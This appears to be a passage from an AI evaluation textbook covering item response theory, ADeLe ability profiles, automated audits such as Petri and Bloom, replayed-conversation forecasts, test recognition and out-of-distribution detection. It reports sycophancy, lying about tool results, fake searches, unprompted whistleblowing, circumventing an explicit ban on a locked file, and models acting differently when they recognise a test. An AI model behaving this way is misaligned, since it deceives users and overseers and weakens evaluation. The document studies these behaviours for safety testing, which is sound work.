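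In practice testers know only which answers were right, and they estimate abilities and difficulties together from a grid of models and questions. Once the difficulties are known, finding a new model's ability is simple. Give it three questions with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, each with a slope of 1, and suppose it gets two right. The best estimate of its ability is the value at which the formula predicts two correct answers out of three. At $\theta = 0.8$ the three chances are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.0, so the estimate is 0.8. Another model that gets two out of three on questions with difficulties 1, 2 and 3 has an estimated ability of 2.8. Both scored 67%, and the second is far better. (With three questions, the 95% margin on either estimate is about 2.6, so nobody should act on it.)

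For an agent, the "ability" in the formula is partly due to the harness, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out in another chapter of its textbook.

### Shorter tests, and the models that break them

IRT also shows which questions are worth asking. The information that a single item gives about ability is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

which is largest when the model has an even chance of success. With a slope of 1, such an item gives 0.25 units. An item three points too easy, which the model answers correctly 95% of the time, gives 0.045. One well-aimed question is worth between five and six easy ones. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so bringing it down to 0.2 takes 100 well-aimed questions or about 550 easy ones.

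An adaptive test exploits this. The program asks a question of medium difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the answer, picks the most informative remaining question, and repeats until the error is small enough. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reviews earlier uses of the idea for language models. Zhuang and colleagues chose items adaptively. Polo and colleagues (tinyBenchmarks) and Kipnis and colleagues (metabench) used a simpler method, in which they picked an informative subset of a benchmark once with IRT, then estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to that subset.

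A short test works because, among the models its designers studied, success on the chosen questions went along with success on the rest, so it depends on the new model resembling those models. Zhou and colleagues stress that every number in an IRT model depends on the population of test-takers and may change with it. That is tolerable for tests of adults, since people in one decade are much like people in the next, but language models change much more over that time.

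To see how a short test can fail, suppose a quarter of the city's 2,400 questions need arithmetic and the rest need knowledge of the rules. In every earlier model the two skills rose together, so a designer who wanted 100 questions could keep 95 on the rules and 5 on arithmetic and still predict the total well. A small model trained to reason at length then gets 98% of the arithmetic questions and 70% of the rules questions right. It scores 77% on all 2,400 questions, but the short test predicts 71%. The designer can't detect this error from the 100 answers, and the error margin is far too small because it was calculated from the earlier models.

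A model that is much better than its predecessors causes a different problem. The questions were chosen because they separated earlier models, so the new model may get all of them right. The formula then gives no finite estimate of its ability, and the program can report only that the model is above the range the test can measure. Shortened tests are therefore least reliable for the releases that people most want to understand.

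A plain random sample of 100 questions avoids the first of these failures, but has a margin of error of about six percentage points at 90% accuracy. The benefits office should ask all 2,400 questions, because they are short and quick to run. Shortening matters more for agent tests, where a single item can take hours. A tester could use a short agent test for routine checks and run the full set whenever a model comes from a new family or was trained in a new way.

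### ADeLe: rating the items first

IRT also can't predict success on a question that no model has yet answered, because it estimates a question's difficulty from models' answers to it. This means it can't predict whether a model will correctly answer a resident's question, which is always new.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", avoids this problem by rating each item from its text. Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026, and a 2025 preprint with the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describes the method and results in detail. ADeLe uses the same scales to describe what an item demands and what a model can do.

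Eleven of the 18 scales cover mental skills, including verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, modelling other minds, and knowing what one doesn't know. Five cover branches of knowledge, from everyday facts to applied sciences, which include law. The last two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more skill: *atypicality*, how unlikely it is that the item or something like it has appeared before, and *volume*, how long a competent person would need. For example, an exercise with ten simple sums needs no more mathematics than an exercise with one, but is more likely to produce an error. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, measures how hard it is to get the item right by chance.

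Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, and a written rubric describes every level with three sample items. The levels also correspond roughly to how many people can do an item. A group of $10^l$ people should have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who gets a level $l$ item right, so about three people in a thousand can do a level 3 item. In a classic psychology test, the person taking it has to predict where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without her knowing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item might rate a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

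The language model GPT-4o applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the tendencies of AI systems, describes the result as a single bank of items that makes otherwise dissimilar tasks comparable. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then settled their differences in a structured procedure. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 across the scales, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 counts as good.

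To measure a model's abilities, the analysis first runs it on the whole bank. For each scale and level, it keeps only the items on which no other scale has a higher rating, so that a failure on a level 3 chemistry item, say, is unlikely to be caused by the item also requiring level 5 logic. It then plots the share of successes against the level and fits a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and natural science, this left nearly 3,800 items and gave an ability of 4.3, which means the model solves about half the items at that level, more at level 3, and fewer at level 5.

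Zhou and colleagues use the same case to show how an ability differs from a score. Llama's average accuracy on those items was 62%. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 items, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas in IRT it would.

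### What the profiles showed

The researchers profiled 15 models: six from OpenAI, from the old Babbage-002 to o1, five from the Llama family, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. None of them is current. The pattern is still informative. Knowledge tracked the size of the model. Models that reason step by step before they answer did better on logic and numbers, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, even when they were small. The small reasoning model in the invented example above, strong on arithmetic and weak on the rules, would fit this pattern. (The result on other minds rests on only about 300 items.)

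The ratings also reveal flaws in the benchmarks. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of almost every other ability. Three sets of questions about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly detect a change in ability. *ADeLe*, an article from Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the method, adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands more. A buyer who saw only one of those scores could not reliably judge whether the model can reason.

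### How well it predicts

The most important test is whether an item's ratings predict success or failure on it. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program, called an *assessor*, to estimate from an item's 19 numbers the chance that the model gets it right. They compared it with two others that work from the text of the question. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they retrained for the task.

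The comparison had three conditions. In the first, the test items came from the same tasks as the training items. In the second, whole tasks were held out of training, and in the third, whole benchmarks were. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would an assessor that always predicts the model's average accuracy. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The numbers in brackets are calibration errors, the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual rate.

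| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Retrained Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, assessors that use the ratings rank items no better than the retrained Llama does. They do better on new items, and on new benchmarks the embeddings do worse than chance. This is probably because the text-based assessors learn which topics and phrasings go with success in the training items, and those associations don't hold for new ones. Once the items had ratings, training an assessor on them took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version.

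Calibration matters as much to a deployer as ranking. If an assessor gives 1,000 questions an average 80% chance of success, about 800 of the answers should be correct. On new benchmarks, predictions based on demand ratings were off by about 4 percentage points, and those from the retrained Llama by about 12.

Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This seems to be a mistake. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which isn't the share of correct predictions and applies to familiar tasks. The AUROC fell to 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the three figures were 0.853, 0.811 and 0.710. Prediction worsened fastest for the reasoning models, and most leading models now reason this way.

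Zhou and colleagues also tested which scales the predictions depend on. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reached an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, so much of the apparent success at predicting ability comes from spotting long items and easy guesses. Without those three, the remaining sixteen still reached 0.827 on familiar tasks and 0.731 on new benchmarks. This matters to the city because its questions are all open-ended, so unguessability would hardly vary. Six well-chosen scales did nearly as well as the full set, at 0.742 on new benchmarks. The main reason to have 18 is therefore that they explain more, since a manager can act on a result like "weak at quantities".

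A profile can predict success without a trained assessor. One formula takes the gap between ability and demand on each scale, converts each gap into a chance of success with the IRT curve, and averages the results. The prediction depends heavily on the type of average. In an example from the preprint, abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 give chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The ordinary average is 67%, which suggests that the model will probably succeed, even though it falls two levels short on the second scale. The geometric mean, which is more sensitive to a single low value, is 52%. The lowest value, 12%, is the right estimate if nothing can make up for the missing skill. In the tests, a setting between the ordinary and the geometric mean ranked items best, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the full set of items. But its calibration error was 0.106, so its percentages are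 only approximate.

### Who did the rating, and on what

GPT-4o rated the demands and was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might have rated items as easy because it can answer them easily. But in the supplement, the size of its disagreement with the human raters had almost no overall relation to whether it failed the item, though on single scales the correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater barely changed the results. Using a much smaller rater, Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.747 to 0.714. The method therefore seems to work with any competent rater.

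People chose the scales, drawing on psychology, studies of animal minds and earlier work on AI. Zhou and colleagues accept that every such scheme reflects its makers' culture. Theirs did much better than two ready-made alternatives, one of them Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals. This shows that their scheme is a useful way to divide up ability, but doesn't rule out others. No scale covers the language of a question, so a Spanish question about rent would get roughly the same ratings as its English translation, and the ratings would not predict the 70% accuracy on Spanish. The ratings also would not reflect the new earnings rule, because it doesn't change the questions.

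The weakest part of the evidence is the source of the test items. All are text, and nearly all come from tidy benchmarks with one known answer. Few test social understanding, spatial reasoning, or the back-and-forth of an agent at work. Hard items are also scarce. The best models in the study still had a fair success rate at level 5, the top level in the data, so their success would drop to 50% only at some higher level. The study estimates that level by fitting a curve that assumes success falls to zero at level 20. Any ability score above 5 is therefore largely extrapolated, and stronger models have come out since. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would split the top category into levels from 5 to 10.

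The "new benchmarks" in the table are new to the assessor, but the study's authors picked all 20 benchmarks. Residents' real questions, with their missing details and panic, probably differ more from the assessor's training data than these benchmarks do. The city can reduce that difference by rating the demands of its own 2,400 questions and training an assessor on the new model's answers to them. Demand ratings could also help define the limits of the tested domain by showing which levels the test items never reached.

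### One number instead of eighteen

Epoch AI's capability index gives each model a single number instead of a profile. One way to build such an index is to apply the IRT curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so that each benchmark has a difficulty and each model an ability. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, if the tests overlap enough. Such an index has a smaller sampling error than any entry in a profile because it draws on far more answers. It is better for measuring how fast models improve or choosing which three of forty to test on the city's questions.

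The city can't use the index alone to decide which of the three models to buy. Two models might both have an index of 3, one with an ability of 4 in knowledge and 2 in calculation, the other with the reverse. On a benefit calculation at level 3, the IRT curve gives the first a 27% chance of success and the second a 73% chance.

How much information a single index loses depends on how closely abilities move together across models. Zhou and colleagues report that Burnell and colleagues found three underlying factors in language models' test results, while Ilić and Gignac, only months later, found a single general one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the different sets of models tested. If one factor does account for most of the differences between models, an index loses little, but the other factors may reappear in the next generation.

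In something close to a direct test, reported in the supplement, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained assessors on that number alone. These assessors had an AUROC of 0.729 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. Assessors trained on the full set of ratings had 0.839, 0.810 and 0.747 respectively. The full set therefore adds about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, but only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the single number even did slightly better than the full set for the two larger of DeepSeek's small reasoning models. The city's questions are a new benchmark to any ready-made assessor, so the staff should expect the smaller gain until they have rated and marked enough questions of their own.

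## Finding behaviour that fixed tests miss

A profile describes only behaviour that somebody decided to measure. The city marks each of its 2,400 questions for accuracy. Suppose the new model also tends to give way when a resident argues, and eventually agrees with someone who wrongly insists that weekend shifts don't count as earnings. The test would miss this because none of the stored questions involves a resident who argues, and the rubric has no mark for standing firm anyway. Another thousand questions of the same kind would narrow the margin of error on accuracy but still wouldn't detect this tendency.

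### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with a much larger product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

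OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that no pre-launch test of the model tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Staff tested mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. In-house experts also talked to the model. A small number of users then tried it, while OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model.

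Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against good test results and happy users and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in an early assessment, OpenAI said this had probably made the model more agreeable. The user trial also relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings tends to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people.

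OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is qualitative. The second promise matters more for future problems, because the experts who noticed this one had no score to support their concern.

### Audits run by other models

Expert conversation is slow, and Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to automate a similar process. A person writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation. The city's might ask for a claimant who worked two weekend shifts, wants to hear that they needn't report them, and gets more upset each time the assistant disagrees. An *auditor* model then writes the instructions for the model under test (the *target*), plays the user, and makes up a plausible result whenever the target uses a tool. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation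 and try another approach. Finally, a *judge* model picks out the important passages in the transcript and scores the whole transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, including one for deceiving the user.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a pilot with 14 target models and 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per target. In some transcripts, targets working as agents inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. When the researchers changed the story so that the company was releasing clean water into the ocean and its documents said this was safe, some models still tried to report it, which a question with a reference answer would be unlikely to reveal.

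Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people still have to supply the ideas. Petri therefore replaces a list of questions with a list of situations. This is an improvement, because a situation can bring out behaviour that its author didn't expect. The average score depends on which situations are listed, so it is useful for comparing models but is a poor measure of how often they misbehave in use.

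Bloom, a companion tool, measures a single behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. Given a description of the behaviour, it identifies what to look for, generates scenarios, runs them with the target model and scores the transcripts. The *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports rates for 16 models on four behaviours, including a form of sycophancy, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. OpenAI could have used such a test in April 2025, but only if someone had thought to check for sycophancy.

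Both tools' results depend on the judge model. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly on that model's mistakes. For Petri, Anthropic reported how well judge models agreed with each other, but not how well they agreed with people. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three newer judges scored Petri audits for harmful compliance, cheating on tasks and sycophancy, and the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.60 to 0.92.

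The auditor also affects the result. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, and Bloom could tell them from unmodified models for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model already had. But for one habit, a growing peppiness, the gap between the two versions was about six points with other auditors and only one point with GPT-5. A low elicitation rate can therefore occur because the target rarely shows the behaviour or because the auditor is bad at eliciting it.

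Anthropic gave Petri to a nonprofit in May, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic said this would keep the tool independent of any AI company. Petri's third version, released at the same time, incorporates Bloom.

### Letting a model choose the tasks

*Automated capability discovery* also lets a model choose the topics. One model proposes a task and a way to mark it, and a second model attempts it. The first model then proposes a different task based on the result, and this repeats many times. A program groups the tasks by similarity so that people can see roughly what the second model can do and where it fails unexpectedly. For the city, such a search might show that the assistant can calculate a claim from a pasted payslip, but not when the payslip covers five weeks.

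The map depends heavily on the model that proposes the tasks. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political test questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral and Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. A gap in the map may mean only that the model proposed no tasks in that area. The model may also mark its own tasks wrongly when they are too hard for it. The method is a good source of new test items if someone checks them, but it can't show that the map is complete.

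### Replaying recorded conversations

A company with a model already in use can test a new model on recorded conversations instead of inventing users. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message, has the new model write the next answer, and grades that answer. In the accuracy formula given at the start, the mix of requests $P$ then comes from real traffic and the behaviour $M$ comes from the new model.

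OpenAI described this in December 2025 as "production evaluations". The fuller 2026 version, *deployment simulation*, adds a forecast that anyone with the data can check. Staff search the new model's answers for unfamiliar misbehaviour, settle on a grading prompt for each kind, and record how often each occurs. After release, they apply the same prompts to real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

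The table gives five of the 20 for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and worst forecasts. The figures are cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
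| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers express the error as a factor,

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{measured}},\ \frac{\text{measured}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

so a forecast of half the true rate and one of double the true rate both have an error of 2. The median across the releases was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst error for GPT-5.4, on the browser trick, was 21.

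Replay was much better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual test 7 times. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as replay, which was more accurate on only 11 of the 20 behaviours. Replay was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

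OpenAI's summary is only partly right to call the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. The team filed a first set before the release on March 6, 2026, then improved its software and filed a new set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected mistakes in both rival forecasts, and each correction made replay look worse by comparison.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its contribution the worst would have been about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict users. Tools are harder to simulate because a replayed agent must not send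 real emails or delete real files. In tests on coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original code and past tool results. When a model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

The forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying. It was for a slight fall, but the true rate more than doubled, and this behaviour is among the closest of the 20 to what went wrong with GPT-4o. One possible explanation is that reliance builds up over many answers, while replay regenerates only one, in a conversation that an older model has shaped up to that point. This is only a guess, and OpenAI's early trials of longer replays didn't improve its estimates.

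The evidence that replay finds unlisted behaviour is also limited. It comes from the browser trick, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and which the search would have found before release. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

The city can replay conversations on a smaller scale. If staff replay 3,000 and never see the assistant give in to a resident who argues, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, because the 95% upper limit after zero cases is about three divided by the sample size. At 10,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to ten cases a day. A deployer without recordings can use public ones, but the estimates will be less accurate. In OpenAI's study, the average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024.

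### When the model recognises the test

Replayed conversations also look like real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from deployment. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Most of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

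A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, where a model might deceive its overseers, compared with 0.018% in real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and recognition on request as close to an upper bound.

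The distance between those bounds matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of test runs, recognises a share $a$ of them as tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining runs is

$$r_{\text{unaware}} = \frac{r}{1-a}$$

With $r$ = 0.5% and $a$ = 27%, the rate in use is 0.7%, close to the rate measured in the test. With $a$ = 99%, it is 50%. A tester who knows only that awareness is between 27% and 99% can't tell whether the rate in use will be near 0.7% or near 50%.

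That is the worst case, and the evidence on how much models change their behaviour is mixed. OpenAI reports that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made audits for cheating much more realistic, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic, worrying behaviour increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5. The decrease was partly because GPT-5.5 had tended to take drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it couldn't reach anyone in charge, and the realistic audits usually gave it someone to contact.

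Recognising a test probably affects a model's baseline knowledge scores least, because it doesn't teach the model the benefit rules, though the model could still answer badly on purpose. Scores for honesty or restraint are more doubtful because they measure only how the target behaves in tests, unless testers have evidence that it took the scenario for real use.

Testers have tried to make audits harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a program that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, and revised the seed instructions. Together these changes cut how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47%. But they also made the temptations in the scenarios less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them, so a fall in misbehaviour after such a change may not mean that a model behaves better.

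A stricter measure is the *realism win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a model judges an audit more realistic than a real transcript. At 50%, the model can't tell them apart. Kissane and colleagues raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that better user messages alone didn't help, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations still made the audits recognisable. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the target criticise each auditor message before the audit continued. This raised the rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Meridian Labs describes Dish, an add-on to Petri that runs the target inside its real production software. In coding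 audits, Dish roughly doubled the rate for Sonnet 4.6, to 21%, and left GPT-5.5 at 3%.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, combine an audit with a replay. They cut a real coding session partway through and have an auditor continue it towards a chosen temptation, such as a locked file that the task requires the agent to change. A judge rated these continuations more realistic than other real sessions 42% of the time, against 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri audits built from scratch. In 900 audits of three recent models, the target never stated outright that it was in a test, and it raised the possibility in five. In these audits, Kimi K3 sometimes got around the lock even after an explicit written ban on doing so, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped. However, the realism figures come from only ten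 source sessions and a separate judge, and the targets might have been better than the judge at telling continuations from real sessions.

Testers can also measure how well the model recognises tests and publish the result beside its score. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests takes little effort, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Beam's developers conceded. Asking the model directly is more informative. The city could show the new model 200 transcripts from its stored questions and 200 from real conversations, and ask which are tests. If the model picks out nearly all the stored ones, staff can still use them to measure accuracy, but they should use replayed conversations to judge how the assistant treats an upset or insistent claimant.

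## Stating where the tested domain ends

The city now has results from its stored questions and from replayed conversations. Before staff can monitor the assistant against those results, they have to decide which of the day's 10,000 conversations the results cover. They could draw the line in any of four places. A request falls inside

- the *training boundary* if it resembles the data that the model learned from;
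- the *test boundary* if it resembles the questions that staff tested;
- the *written boundary* if it meets conditions that staff set down in advance;
- the *performance boundary* if the model is likely to answer it correctly.

Suppose the city's written conditions allow typed questions in English about either benefit, and nobody has tested Spanish yet. The four boundaries would then classify some ordinary requests differently.

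| Request | Training | Test | Written | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy question about rent, in Spanish | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| A question about part-time earnings, after the law changed | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| A claim by a fisherman who is paid a share of the catch | Probably inside | Outside | Inside | Unknown |
| A question about a parking fine | Inside | Outside | Outside | Perhaps inside |

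The assistant answers the Spanish question correctly. A monitor that enforced either the test boundary or the written one would still make the resident wait an hour for a human to give her the same answer. But the city can't yet know that the assistant's answer was right, and three in ten of its other answers are wrong.

The earnings question, by contrast, resembles the test questions, but the assistant still applies the old rule. Resemblance to the test data is therefore an imperfect sign that a question falls within the tested domain, which also includes the conditions of the test, such as the law in force.

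Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three problems for a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the written boundary of a car built for Europe, and the remedy is to keep the car out of China. A rare European sign is inside the boundary, but the training images may contain too few examples, in which case the developers need to collect more. The car may also misread a sign that the training images do contain, because the developers' training settings left a gap in what the model learned, and the remedy is to retrain it.

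### Why the training data can't mark the boundary

The training boundary made sense for small image classifiers, because researchers could list every training image and every class. Even so, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states in its definition that researchers must specify the distribution to suit the application.

The city can't specify this boundary for a language model whose training data is undisclosed. Seeing the data would help little, because nearly every long message is new. If a resident writes 30 words and has three reasonable choices for each, that one message has $3^{30}$, or about 200 trillion, possible versions, which is more than the number of words in a 20-trillion-word training set. Requiring a close match to the training data would therefore put almost every message outside the boundary. A looser comparison would put almost all of them inside,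 since most ordinary text resembles something in a collection that large.

Images raise the same difficulty. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that even routine test images almost never fall within the range of images that blending training images can produce. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be inside.

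There is also a commercial reason to drop the training boundary. People buy a language model because it can handle requests that nobody foresaw, so an alarm on every unfamiliar request would go off during the very use they bought it for.

### The "wrong question" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most OOD detectors would fail even with a well-defined reference distribution. These detectors usually take a classifier trained on known classes and check for unusual features, which are the numbers it computes from an input, or for low confidence. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs has learned only what distinguishes the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane happens to share some of the features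 that mark a dog.

In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', so a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A detector based on confidence can also make the opposite mistake and flag an ordinary photograph, because a classifier may be unsure which label to give when the photograph shows several objects.

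Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs and using larger models both helped, but neither eliminated errors. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" trained on examples of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models did better, but on a hard set of images, any detector using even a very large model's features would still have an error of over 5%.

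A model that estimates how probable each input is might seem to solve the problem, and a language model does estimate the probability of text. But the odds that an input $x$ came from elsewhere depend on a ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

where ID means "in-distribution", and the model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, one centred on 0 for familiar data and one centred on 2 for foreign data. The values −2 and 2 are equally improbable as familiar data. But the ratio is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.002 at −2, so the first value probably comes from the foreign source and the second almost certainly doesn't. Nobody can compute the ratio without some idea of what the foreign data look like.

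It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The overlap between cats and dogs arose because training did not reward the network for learning the difference. Training a model to write both English and Spanish does reward it for representing the difference between them, so a detector could probably find it. The argument about probability applies directly, since a long and clumsy English message about rent may be less probable than a short, fluent request for a poem, even though the poem request is the one the city would want to catch.

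Their test on text also raises a doubt about the aim. They trained BART, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When set to accept 95% of familiar examples, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second collection, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers. If BART judges those sentences correctly, a deployer loses nothing when the detector accepts them.

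Li and colleagues advise developers to choose between detecting a shift and coping with it, and note that many users would prefer a system that copes with mild changes. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images cut its accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar ones.

### Detecting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues had already proposed to drop the distribution and look for mistakes. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

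$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the right one. A monitor should reject whatever lies outside this set. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly wants "in-distribution" to mean the inputs on which a model predicts reliably. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and offers a definition based on performance.

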